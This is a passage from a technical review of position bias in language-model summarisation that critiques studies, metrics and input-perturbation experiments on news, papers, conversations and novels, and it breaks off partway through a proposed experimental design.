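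The average position was 0.54 for the human summaries and 0.57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while most of the models put extra weight on the final chapters. GPT 5.4 did this while skipping fewer chapters than the human summaries did (17% compared with 22%). As with news, the models selected later content than people did, but here this made their selections less balanced. A tendency to select later text would explain both results, while a tendency towards balance would explain only the news results.

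Hicke and colleagues also ran prompts that gave only the title and author, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The average position across the models was 0.53, against 0.56 or 0.57 with the full text. The extra weight on endings therefore seems to come from having the text in the input rather than from training. The comparison is imperfect because nearly a quarter of the sentences written without the text matched no chapter.

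### Swapping two documents

Rahimi and colleagues joined two unrelated documents and had the models summarise them in both orders, which moved content without breaking up either text. This tests the effect of position well, because neither document becomes more important by coming second. They counted how many of a document's sentences the summary drew on in each position. The table shows how that number changed when the document moved from first to second, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

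| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +0.74* | +0.60* | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.35* | +0.20* | −0.84* |
| Mistral-7B | +0.84* | +0.76* | +0.59* |
| Phi-3-mini | +0.47* | +0.12 | +0.39* |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.38* | +0.23* | +0.33* |

Order made a significant difference in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and in 11 of those the models drew more on a document when it came second. Mistral used 4.58 sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article when it came first and 5.42 when it came second. Rahimi and colleagues call the effects modest, but an 18% increase seems large for a change that should make no difference. The prompt also asked for the key point of each article, which pushes a model to cover both and probably limits the effect of order.

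Ma tested a newer model with a different measure and found the opposite preference, for the first of three articles. The direction of the effect evidently varies, but reordering the documents changed the summary in both experiments.

The paper's conclusion rests mainly on a second analysis of the same summaries. The team compared the average position of the selected sentences within each document across the two orders. The difference was significant in only 3 of 30 tests, which the team describes as 90% "positional stability".

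Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. To show that, researchers would decide in advance what size of difference counts as negligible and then check whether the data rule out anything larger, which Rahimi and colleagues did not do. Their results do put some limit on the effect, since a test on 500 pairs would usually detect a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation, and 3 significant results in 30 is not far above the one or two expected by chance. But the tests compare only averages, so they would miss a model whose selections moved from the middle of an article towards both ends.

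These tests have a bigger problem as evidence of selection by content. A program that selects only by position, copying the first sentence of each article, would pass all 30 because it picks the same sentences whichever article comes first. The tests suggest that an article's place in the input has little effect on which part of the article a model uses, but they cannot show why the model uses that part.

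### Longer documents

For longer texts, the team used 200 scientific papers from ArXiv, 200 US government reports from the GovReport dataset and 157 sets of articles from Multi-News. They compared the positions of each model's selections with those of the references using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. Asterisks again mark significant differences.

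| | ArXiv | GovReport | Multi-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.123* | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.046* | 0.005 | 0.027* |
| Mistral-7B | 0.119* | 0.077* | 0.216* |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.019 | 0.027* | 0.028 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.026 | 0.033* | 0.028* |

This is the best evidence in the paper for its view. No model except Mistral had a gap above 0.033 on the government reports or the news sets, and a large U shape would show up in this statistic, though an average could mask it. GPT-3.5-Turbo was far from the references on scientific papers but very close to them on government reports, even though the reports were longer. A fixed preference for certain positions would not easily produce that difference.

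On scientific papers, however, the models drew too much on the beginnings and ends. Mistral took 38% of its selections from the first section, compared with 27% for the references. In an appendix, Rahimi and colleagues attribute the gaps on ArXiv to "systematic under-selection of middle sections", the pattern they set out to refute. Wan and colleagues had found models less faithful to the middle of such papers, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest.

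On Multi-News, the team cites median positions near 0.5 as evidence that models use the middle. However, Mistral's median was 0.381, against 0.537 for its references. The reference figure was higher for Mistral than for the other models, so its summaries probably came from a different mix of examples, but the gap between Mistral and its references is still large. This was also an easy test of whether models lose the middle of a long input, because the prompt told them to summarise each article and the inputs averaged only about 3,000 tokens.

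It is unclear what these results imply for current models. Li and colleagues tested question answering in October 2026 and found that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters generally had more severe position bias. Four of the five models here are far smaller than that. Larger models might therefore depend less on position when summarising too, but in the study of novels, larger models gave more weight to endings.

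### What remains when the summary gets shorter

Position is only an indirect guide to whether a model chooses well. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) instead examined what kind of information models select. They had 13 models summarise each document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The idea is that a model with less space will drop what matters least, so the shortest summaries show what it treats as most important.

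They tracked the information with questions, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?":

1. GPT-4o reads sample summaries of different lengths and writes questions that most documents of that type should answer. The researchers merge the duplicates, which leaves 10 to 21 questions for each type of document.
2. A smaller model answers each question from the full document and splits the answer into separate claims.
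3. A fact-checking model decides which of those claims the summary supports.

The score for a question is the share of the claims in its answer that the summary supports. If the answer contains four claims and a 20-word summary supports one, the question scores 0.25 at that length.

The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The team chose mostly unusual tasks, such as summarising a related-work section on its own, because models were unlikely to have seen many examples in training. The models included several versions of Llama, Mistral and OLMo, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

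For clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries usually included the study's focus and the condition treated. The study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. Longer summaries largely kept what the shorter ones contained. The weaker models followed length limits poorly, which makes the method less reliable for them.

The models were also consistent. Each wrote five summaries of every document at every length, and the researchers checked whether the same claims appeared each time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other documents. At the level of whole questions, the correlation between runs averaged 0.98, but a baseline that selects text at random reached 0.92, so this figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears. Questions with long answers probably score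 well under almost any method.

A program that always copies the opening is perfectly consistent, so consistency does not show that the models select by content. Abstracts usually open with the problem and end with the conclusions, with the design and statistics in between. Trienes and colleagues never changed this order, so a preference for both ends could produce part of the hierarchy of topics they found. Such a preference probably cannot explain all of it. Zhou and colleagues extended the method to news and chats, and found that models' selections differed sharply from those of simple rules based on the opening, word frequency or TextRank.

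Trienes and colleagues also report that how frequent a piece of information is, measured as the share of documents in the collection that address the topic, does not by itself predict its salience. Only 26% of the trial abstracts mention adverse effects, for example, but when an abstract does mention them, the summaries include them fairly consistently. So a topic can be rare in a type of document and still get into the summary. The finding does not show the effect of repetition within a document, such as when one abstract mentions adverse effects five times instead of once.

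### Agreement with human ratings

If models select by content, they should select what people who know the subject consider important. Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts, including physicians for the clinical trials, to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. They concluded that the models' selections agree only weakly with human judgement. The results for individual document types are more mixed. The table shows how well the experts' ratings correlated with one another, with GPT-4o-mini's selections and with the random baseline.

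| | Between experts | GPT-4o-mini and experts | Random text and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The experts hardly agreed with each other on the related-work and astrophysics sections, so a low score for the model there is not evidence of poor selection. On meetings, GPT-4o-mini came close to the level of agreement between people. The clinical trials are the troubling case, because the experts agreed moderately well and the model did barely better than random text. All of these correlations are imprecise because there were so few questions.

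The physicians' ratings give some idea of what went wrong. The physicians rated the statistical results of a trial 5 out of 5, but these scored only 2.5 in the models' summaries. Implications and recommendations scored 4.6 in the summaries, though the physicians rated them 2.0. One physician wrote that readers should decide the implications for themselves. But the physicians were rating types of information in general, and people do not necessarily write summaries that match such ratings.

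The researchers also asked the models to rate how important each question was, but these ratings were a poor guide to what the models selected in their summaries. Across repeated runs, OLMo's ratings correlated with one another at only 0.20 and GPT-4o's at 0.76. The best correlation between a model's ratings and its own summaries was 0.56.

The ratings were often closer to human judgement than the summaries. On the three document types with both figures for GPT-4o, its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.44 to 0.56, while its summaries correlated with them at 0.24 or 0.25. A model may be able to identify important content when asked and still leave it out of a summary. Trienes and colleagues suggest telling the model explicitly what to prioritise.

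### What readers highlight

The more recent *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found much better agreement with people. The researchers used 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least 12 readers on a public platform. They asked GPT-5.4 to rank each document's sentences by importance and kept the top fifth. Readers tend to highlight early and long sentences, so the researchers compared each popular highlight with other sentences of similar length at nearly the same point in the document.

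GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the popular highlights and 19.9% of the matched sentences. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better. Keeping the opening of each document gave almost no difference between the two rates, as expected when position is held constant. A single reader's highlights were also scored against those of everyone else. On the documents where this was possible, the gap between popular highlights and matched sentences was 18.2 percentage points for the reader and 18.4 for GPT-5.4.

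Counting words accounts for some of this, since Luhn's 1958 method, which scores sentences by their frequent words, had an advantage of 8.8 points. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking which sentences were important to keep gave 15.8 points, while asking which a typical reader would highlight gave 7.4.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who work for the highlighting company Glasp, discuss the apparent conflict with Trienes and colleagues and leave it unresolved. They point out that their readers marked passages for their own use instead of rating general questions, and that their models ranked sentences instead of writing summaries. The second difference could matter a lot, because ranking sentences is closer to rating than to writing, and GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts better than its summaries did.

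Matching sentences by position shows that content affects what a model selects, but it cannot show that position has no effect, because the comparison holds position constant. A model could choose the more important of two neighbouring sentences and still give too much weight to the first page. Elaraby and Litman (*ARC*, 2026) looked for both effects in summaries of legal opinions in which annotators had already marked the key arguments. These arguments made up only 7.7% of the text, yet the best of eight small open models covered about 73% of the facts in the arguments. That would be hard without some sensitivity to content, but they still found that coverage suffered for arguments in some positions in the input.

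## What a position pattern must be compared with

In a study by Rahimi and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles drew on sentences with an average position of 0.40, where 0 is the start of the article and 1 is the end. The summaries therefore favour the opening compared with even use of the article, which would average 0.50, but lean towards the end compared with the human references, which averaged 0.32. Neither comparison shows whether the sentences deserved selection, or whether the model would still have used them in a different position.

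A position pattern can therefore be judged against four standards, each of which works only under certain conditions: even use of the whole input, the positions that human references draw on, independent judgements of importance, and the model's behaviour when the same content is moved.

### Ten sentences, two summaries

A mean or median position near the middle of an article does not rule out a U shape. Suppose one summariser uses sentences 1, 2, 9 and 10 of a ten-sentence article, and another uses sentences 4, 5, 6 and 7. The mean and median positions are 5.5 for both summarisers, even though the first uses nothing from the middle. The medians near 0.5 that Rahimi and colleagues reported for Multi-News are therefore weak evidence that models use the middle.

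The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions instead. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work it takes to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. For numbered sentences, this comes to

W(P, Q) = Σ |F(i) − G(i)|

F(i) is the share of P's selections that fall at or before sentence i, G(i) is the same share for Q, and the sum runs over all positions. When both summarisers pick the same number of sentences, it is easier to pair their picks in order and average the gaps. Here the pairs are (1, 4), (2, 5), (9, 6) and (10, 7). Every gap is 3, so the distance is 3 positions.

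The distance still depends on which pattern one compares with. The summariser that uses both ends and the one that uses the middle are each 1.5 positions away from uniform use of all ten sentences. Distance from uniform use therefore doesn't distinguish a U shape from its opposite, so it is safer to look at the full distribution as well.

The distance is also easy to miscalculate in SciPy, a widely used Python library, which takes the positions and their weights as separate inputs. Someone who enters the ten shares (four of 0.25 and six of 0) as positions will get a distance of 0 in this example, because the two lists contain the same numbers.

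### Even use of the whole input

It is fair to expect a summary to draw evenly on all parts of its input if important content is equally likely to appear anywhere. Shuffling separate items makes this true on average. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* found no noticeable position bias in human summaries of tweets, or in model summaries of shuffled tweets. But when the tweets are ordered by dialect, summaries can favour whichever group comes first, as Ma notes in discussing the same work. A simple preference for early tweets should have appeared with shuffled inputs too, so the grouping itself seems to matter.

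News does not meet the condition. Ravaut and colleagues plotted a line for even use of the source beside their results, and on eight of their ten datasets the human-written references drew more on the opening. Measured against that line, those references would also count as biased.

Conversations have no inverted pyramid, so even use seems more reasonable for them. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025), in *PoSum-Bench*, collected 2,273 English and 500 French conversations, from Twitter exchanges averaging 103 words to public meetings averaging over 10,000. They tested ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and also GPT-4o. Their method needs no human summary, because it works from what the model left out:

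1. Compare every sentence of the conversation with every summary sentence by meaning, and keep the best match for each conversation sentence.
2. Rescale these scores, and count a sentence as skipped if its score is below μ − ασ, where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and α is normally 1.
3. Compute a leading score, which is higher when the skipped sentences come late, and a recency score, which is higher when they come early.
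4. Label the summary by whichever score is higher, or as neutral if they are equal.

If the model skips only one sentence, at position p out of n, the scores are

leading = ln(p + 1) / ln(n + 1)

recency = ln(n − p + 2) / ln(n + 1)

When several sentences are skipped, the method adjusts each sentence's term for its place among them, takes a weighted sum of the terms, and divides by the number skipped. The weights grow exponentially with sentence length, so a skipped sentence counts about 150 times as much as one five words shorter, and the longest one largely determines the result.

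To validate the method, the team built nine kinds of synthetic summary with a known bias. Each copied 15%, 25% or 35% of a conversation, taken from the start, from the end, or at random with the first and last sentences excluded. On short English conversations, the method labelled 82% of the first-35% summaries as leading and 78% of the last-35% summaries as recency. With the 15% versions, it did so for 69% and 61%.

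The method can therefore detect a strong bias across many summaries, but it is unreliable for a single one. In one of the paper's examples, the summary is just the first of six messages. The method counted only the second message as skipped, which gives a leading score of 0.56 and a recency score of 0.92, so the summary counts as biased towards the end.

Sun and colleagues' main finding is that position bias is stronger in short dialogues. They measure its magnitude as the absolute difference between the two scores, multiplied by ln(e + T), where T is the number of tokens in the conversation. The table gives the range of average magnitudes for the English conversations.

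| | Short (about 670 tokens) | Medium (about 10,600) | Long (about 20,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models | 1.34–1.62 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.49 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, from the start | 1.45–1.55 | 0.24–0.35 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Synthetic, from the end | 1.46–1.51 | 0.23–0.32 | 0.11–0.18 |
| Synthetic, random from between | 1.86–1.96 | 0.14–0.26 | 0.05–0.11 |

The control in the bottom row has no built-in lean towards either end, yet it has the highest magnitude in short conversations. The measure ignores direction, so leanings in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. A figure of 1.5 for a model therefore isn't evidence of a strong bias.

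The drop in scores with length is also doubtful, since it appears in the synthetic summaries too, and the researchers fixed their bias in advance. Dividing by the number of skipped sentences lowers the scores when a long conversation has many of them. The models' scores fall further than the synthetic ones, so part of the drop may be real. Sun and colleagues warn that the drop might reflect poor coverage of long conversations rather than balance.

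The direction labels are more informative. On short English conversations, every model had more leading labels than recency labels, and GPT-4o had the largest gap (61% leading, 29% recency). But this result is sensitive to α. With α at 0.9 instead of 1, nine of the ten open models had more recency labels than leading labels.

Even a stable lean towards one part of a conversation would not establish bias, because that part may be more important and the method does not measure importance. Suppose a customer service chat ends with thanks and goodbyes. A good summary leaves these out, which raises its leading score. Sun and colleagues found a slight lean towards the end of French call-centre conversations and suggested that problems tend to get resolved there, which would make the end more important. The lean towards the opening of short English chats could also reflect importance. The synthetic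 summaries cannot settle this, because they test whether the method detects where text came from, not whether that text was important enough to include.

The method also misses the U shape. Suppose that all sentences in the ten-sentence article are equally long and that the method counts exactly the unused ones as skipped. The leading score then equals the recency score for the summary from both ends and for the summary from the middle, so the method counts both summaries as neutral.

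### The positions that references draw on

Chhabra and colleagues judge position bias against human reference summaries, not against even use of the input. They call a summary position-biased only if it relies heavily on parts of the input that the references do not use. They regard a model's preference for the opening as desirable if the references share it.

The researchers divided each article into ten segments of nearly equal length and linked each summary sentence to the article sentence with the most similar wording. They then compared how a model's summaries and the reference summaries were distributed over the segments, using the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions as their measure of bias. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-13B, Dolly-v2-7B, and versions of BART and Pegasus not fine-tuned for the task.

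- On CNN/DailyMail and a second news collection, News Summary, the references favoured the opening, and the three large language models stayed close to them.
- On Reddit posts, the references drew evenly on the text. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2 stayed close to them, but Dolly did not.
- On XSum, the references also drew evenly on the text, but all five models strongly favoured the opening.

BART was far from the references on all four datasets.

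Chhabra and colleagues suggest that models rely on the opening when they have to compress a very long article into a sentence or two. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because XSum articles averaged 19 sentences, compared with 33 for CNN/DailyMail, and the News Summary references were also about one sentence long.

The XSum references are a more likely cause. They are introductions removed from the articles, and the annotators hired by Suhara and Alikaniotis could not fully reconstruct about half of them from the remaining text. If a reference has no true source in the article, the sentence with the closest wording could be anywhere, which would make the references' sources look evenly spread. Rahimi and colleagues traced sources with a cross-encoder and found instead that GPT-3.5-Turbo drew on later sentences than the XSum references did. The two studies used the same standard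 and the same dataset but reached opposite conclusions about GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A small distance from the references may only mean that a model has learned the habits of one dataset. After fine-tuning on one of the four datasets, BART and Pegasus matched the reference positions on that dataset but not on the others. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, had a distance of 0.015 on XSum, where the other models did badly. According to Ravaut and colleagues, the Flan instruction data include XSum, so Flan-T5 had probably seen such summaries in training.

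The standard also treats the references' selection as correct. If the people who wrote them skimmed the later paragraphs, a model will look unbiased when it neglects those paragraphs to the same degree, and biased if it includes an important fact from them that the references missed. Because the distributions combine all the articles, a program could also get a distance of zero by picking sentences at random, as long as it drew on each segment as often as the references did.

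The XSum references are an especially doubtful guide to position. On XSum, models further from the reference positions tended to have higher ROUGE scores against the same references, with rank correlations of about 0.9 to 1.0 across five models. On Reddit and News Summary, models further from the reference positions tended to have lower scores (−0.8 to −1.0). Five models is a small sample, but if the XSum positions showed where the right content was, departing from them should have lowered the ROUGE scores.

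Results from tests of summary quality also depend on whether the metric uses a reference. Ravaut and colleagues checked whether summaries get worse when the content used by the reference comes later in the article. For GPT-3.5 on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 fell as that content came later (a correlation of −0.32), while SummaC, which uses no reference, rose slightly (0.16). The two results are compatible because SummaC measures whether the source supports the summary, and a summary can miss an important fact near the end of the article and still be true to the source.

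These distances are hard to judge without a unit, and Chhabra and colleagues give none for figures such as Llama-2's 0.044 on Reddit. Rahimi and colleagues scale positions from 0 to 1, so their distances are easier to interpret. For example, Mistral's 0.078 on scientific papers means its selections would have to move by an average of about 8% of a paper's length to match the references.

### Independent judgements of importance

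A single reference summary shows only what one person included. Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026), in *Not Worth Mentioning?*, used five summaries of each document and scored every proposition (roughly a clause) by how many of the five mentioned it. Their 32 documents covered 16 genres, including court proceedings and travel guides.

About 78% of the sentences appeared in none of the summaries. Among the propositions that did appear, the largest group appeared in only one of the five summaries, so scoring against a single reference will often penalise a reasonable choice.

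Earlier propositions had somewhat higher importance scores, with a correlation of −0.12 between position and score. The relationship remained after Zeldes and colleagues accounted for a proposition's length, its role in the text and how central it was to the text's structure, but position was the weakest of the factors they tested. Across this mix of genres, then, only a slight preference for the opening would be justified.

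Scores like these make it possible to hold importance roughly constant. One could take the propositions that three of the five summaries mention and check whether a model includes the early ones more often than the late ones. This would test position bias better than comparing averages, because it would not count a preference for the opening as bias when the opening is more important.

The test fails if people do not agree on what matters, as happened with the experts who rated astrophysics papers for Trienes and colleagues. It can also fail if position influences the judges. Although the five writers made their judgements independently of the model, they presumably read each document from the top, so their own position bias could explain some of the advantage of early propositions.

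### The same content somewhere else

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* defines positional bias as sensitivity to where information appears, beyond the content itself. Moving the content tests for this directly. The test requires no reference summaries or ratings, because it compares the model's summaries of different orders with each other. A balanced design like Ma's also cancels out differences in importance between the articles. But the test assumes that moving content does not change its importance, which is more plausible for separate news articles than for the turns of a conversation or the sections of a scientific paper.

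The result also depends on what researchers measure after the move. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on sets of news articles and found that input position had minimal effects on performance. However, it measured performance with ROUGE, which can miss a change in which content the model selects. The two experiments that compared summaries with each source article, one by Ma and one by Rahimi and colleagues, both found an effect of order.

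If a model produces different summaries for two orders of the same input, it is sensitive to position, but the difference does not show which summary is better. A stable result does not show that the model selects content well either, since a program that always copies first sentences is also stable.

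## What changing the input changes besides the cue

Moving a sentence is meant to change only its position, but almost every edit has side effects, and a summariser may respond to those instead of to the cue.

| Edit | Intended change | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling all sentences | Position of everything | Pronouns lose their names, causes part from their effects, the text reads unnaturally |
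| Moving one sentence | Position of one fact | New neighbours, a gap where it stood, and a shift of one place for every sentence in between |
| Inserting a sentence | Position of a new fact | Extra length, and a sentence that may not belong |
| Swapping documents | Order of the documents | Broken chronology and cross-references, and unequal moves if lengths differ |
| Pasting a second copy | Number of mentions | Extra length, a second position for the fact, and a hint of emphasis or error |
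| Adding a paraphrased copy | Number of mentions | Extra length, new wording, sometimes new facts, and the look of a second source |

### What a sentence loses when it moves

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, asked annotators to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that each made sense alone and kept its meaning. About 30% made sense without changes, and the annotators judged about 10% impossible to repair. Annotators typically replaced "she" with a name, deleted a "therefore", or added a setting the context had implied, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". In a pilot study, news was much harder to repair than Wikipedia.

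A shuffled article still contains the context for each sentence, but a reader may connect a sentence to the wrong part of the article. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) shows a similar error in an extractive summary of a CNN article. The article says that most people who try to climb Everest fail, that they leave rubbish behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team will go up to collect some. The summary left out the part about rubbish, so the team seemed to be going because most climbers fail.

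Annotators found problems in 30.3% of 1,600 summaries by 16 extractive systems. In 15.4% of the summaries, a pronoun or similar phrase had no clear referent, and in 10.7% a sentence depended on earlier context that was missing. Copying the first three sentences caused the fewest problems, partly because those sentences stay together and nothing comes before them. Moving some sentences therefore does more damage than moving others. An article's first sentence usually still makes sense when moved to the end, whereas a late sentence moved to the front may open with "But he". If a model ignores that late sentence because it makes no sense there, the experiment will underestimate lead bias.

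Language models can easily detect shuffling. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (Laban, Dai and colleagues, 2021), GPT2-medium, without training on the task, gave the original of a Wall Street Journal article a higher probability than the shuffled version 91.2% of the time. Shuffling blocks of sentences disrupts the text less because most neighbouring sentences stay together. Across news, legislation and Reddit posts, the model's accuracy fell from about 94% when single sentences were shuffled to 78% with blocks of five. People still recognised the original news articles about 94% of the time with blocks of five, so readers could still notice the disruption.

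*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) treats shuffling as a way to remove positional cues. With shuffled input, summaries by Llama-3-8B covered more of the source (0.891, up from 0.843), but the rate at which they changed its framing reached 21.2%, which the paper counts as a deterioration. It is not obvious why removing positional cues alone would change the framing. Grenander and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by comparing shuffled articles with reversed ones, which keep neighbouring sentences together.

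Swapping whole documents avoids most broken references, so Rahimi and colleagues' swap of two unrelated texts is a cleaner test than shuffling. Related documents can still depend on each other, as when one article mentions "the second fire this week". Documents of different lengths also move by different amounts. If a 300-word article changes places with a 900-word one, the short article moves by 900 words and the long one by 300. Ma avoided this by using articles of similar length.

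### Inserted and repeated text

A model may treat an inserted sentence differently because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, from December 2023, describes a test that added a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco to a long collection of essays on startups. When asked about the most fun thing to do in the city, Claude 2.1 often replied that the text gave no answer, and it scored 27%. Yet it could answer a question about a sentence that was originally in one of the essays, wherever that essay appeared in the collection. When the model's response was started with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", its score on the original test rose to 98%. The model could apparently find the inserted sentence but tended not to rely on it.

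*Context Rot* (2025), from the AI retrieval company Chroma, found almost the reverse with 18 newer models. When the surrounding text was a collection of essays, the models retrieved sentences on an unrelated topic more easily than sentences that blended in. With scientific papers, it made little difference. The inserted sentence's position had no notable effect, but longer inputs lowered performance, and shuffling the surrounding text also affected the results. These experiments tested question answering. Summarisation adds a further difficulty, because a model may be right to leave out a sentence unrelated to the rest of an article.

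Pasting a copy of an early sentence at the end of an article changes both repetition and position, because the fact now appears both early and at the end. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) shows why an experiment should vary the two separately. Wang gave 13 language models a word repeated up to 30 times and measured the probability of the same word coming next. Immediately after the copies, this probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off in the three models tested. When a short unfinished sentence followed the copies, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", the probability usually rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 0.223 with three copies and fell to 0.065 with 30.

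The paper's main statistic is the average fall from each word's peak to its value at 30 copies, which was positive in all 13 models. But this average could not have been negative, because each peak is the highest value over a range that includes 30 copies. The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 peaked before 30 copies.

Wang's controls are a good example for work on summarisation. On four of the models, Wang replaced the 30 copies with random words of the same total length, replaced them with 30 copies of an unrelated word, or removed them. The target's probability dropped below 0.001 each time, so neither length nor repetition in general explains the result. However, the experiment tested single words rather than facts, and most curves were still rising after the first copy, so it does not suggest that one duplicate would make a fact less likely to enter a summary.

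Paraphrasing the repeated copy avoids the oddity of identical text but may change the meaning. *perturber* (2026), a service that makes meaning-preserving edits, describes free paraphrasing as confounded because it can also improve accuracy. A clearer wording could make a summariser more likely to include a fact even if the fact appeared only once. Readers may also mistake a paraphrase for independent confirmation, so the experiment should make clear that both versions come from the same source, as Schuster and colleagues did when they separated repetition from a true majority.

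### Rewording without moving

A researcher can repair a moved sentence by replacing "he" with a name, but rewording can affect a summary even when nothing moves. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, tested this as follows:

1. For each sentence of the reference summary, find the article sentence with the most similar wording. The similarity score, TF-IDF, gives rare shared words more weight.
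2. Have Llama-2-13B paraphrase that article sentence, and put the paraphrase in its place.
3. Have a model summarise the original article and the edited one, and score both summaries against the reference.

Askari and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Dolly-v2-7B on CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Reddit posts and a second news collection. Editing the CNN/DailyMail articles lowered ROUGE-2 by 21% to 32%. Summarising the unedited articles a second time changed it by less than 1%, so sampling noise cannot explain the fall. The researchers conclude that the models are inconsistent summarisers that switch to other sentences and lose important information.

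The edit changed the summaries, but it is uncertain how much their content changed. The team chose sentences that shared words with the reference, and paraphrasing removed some of those words from the article. A summary that reported the same fact in the new words would score lower on ROUGE. BERTScore, which compares meaning, fell by less than 1% for every model except Dolly, which lost 5.8%. BERTScore values tend to lie close together, so a small drop does not rule out a real change in content, but it gives little support for a large one.

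In a control experiment with Llama-2, paraphrasing the relevant sentences lowered ROUGE-2 on CNN/DailyMail by 19.8%, while paraphrasing the same number of other sentences lowered it by only 3.6%. This gap may reflect word overlap rather than the importance of the sentences, because the other sentences shared fewer words with the reference and paraphrasing them had less overlap to remove. A better control would paraphrase unimportant sentences that share as many words with the reference as the important ones do.

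The evidence that models switched sentences has a similar weakness, because Askari and colleagues traced each summary sentence to its source by wording. If the paraphrase changes "lawsuit" to "legal action" but the summary still uses "lawsuit", this method may match the summary to another sentence that contains the word, even though the model used the same fact as before.

Some paraphrases also changed the facts, and a summariser should respond to such changes. A "dirt-covered and emaciated" dog became "badly injured and severely underweight". A Reddit user who was 18 when writing about an event from five years earlier became someone who was 18 at the time of the event.

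GPT-3.5 was an exception on XSum, where its ROUGE-2 score rose by 13%. It fell by 8% in a rerun on a tenth of the data with the temperature set to zero. The team generated summaries of the original articles in September 2023 and of the edited articles in December. OpenAI was regularly updating the model, so some of the difference may come from changes to the model rather than the edits.

Human ratings would be the best check on the change in content, but they are inconclusive. Students rated the relevance of XSum and Reddit summaries from 1 to 5. After the edit, ratings fell for five of the eight model-dataset combinations and rose for three. The largest fall, from 4.38 to 3.72, was for GPT-3.5 on XSum, but the change of model version may also have caused it.

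An experiment that repairs references should therefore use the repaired sentences in every version of the text, including the one in the original order. Any effect of the rewording then appears in all of them and cancels out.

### A missing letter in the opening

A tiny edit to the input can sharply reduce how often summaries are measured as including a given sentence. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) measured how often summaries of Multi-News article sets included the opening sentences of the first article, before and after various edits. The table gives these rates in per cent.

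| | Unedited | Letter deleted | Synonym used | Paraphrased | Moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 87.4 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Pegasus | 82.7 | 24.4 | 38.6 | 24.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 91.5 | 91.5 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 75.8 | 16.4 |

In the letter, synonym and paraphrase columns, the sentence stays in the same place, so position cannot explain the falls. Either the model stopped using the sentence or the matching method stopped recognising it. The paper counts a sentence as included if its edited version is present in the summary, but does not specify the matching method.

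BART probably dropped many of the misspelt sentences, if the same matching method was used for every model. A method that needs a near-exact match could deny BART credit just for correcting a misspelt name. But GPT-3.5 and Claude, which usually write their own sentences, still scored above 90% with a letter missing, and a method that recognises their rewritten sentences should not fail over one letter. The chatbots' smaller falls after paraphrasing, of 4 to 19 points, are harder to interpret, because a method that is sensitive to wording could produce them without any change in content.

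Researchers could settle this by comparing every summary with both the original and the edited wording, and having people check a sample for the fact. If a summary of the edited article matches only the original wording, the model kept the fact and the method missed it.

The falls in the last column may not be strong evidence of a position effect, even though moving a sentence leaves its wording unchanged. They are suspiciously large, given that the other articles in a Multi-News set often report the main fact too, so a summary could still include it after one sentence had moved. The method may have been responding to that sentence's wording more than to its fact.

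### Crossing position with repetition

A cleaner test would vary position and repetition separately and hold the rest of the input steady. One way to build it is with separate news items, each of which makes sense alone:

1. Take an input with room for 12 short items of equal length. Eight of them stay in place throughout. Places 2 and 4 count as early, and places 9 and 11 as late.
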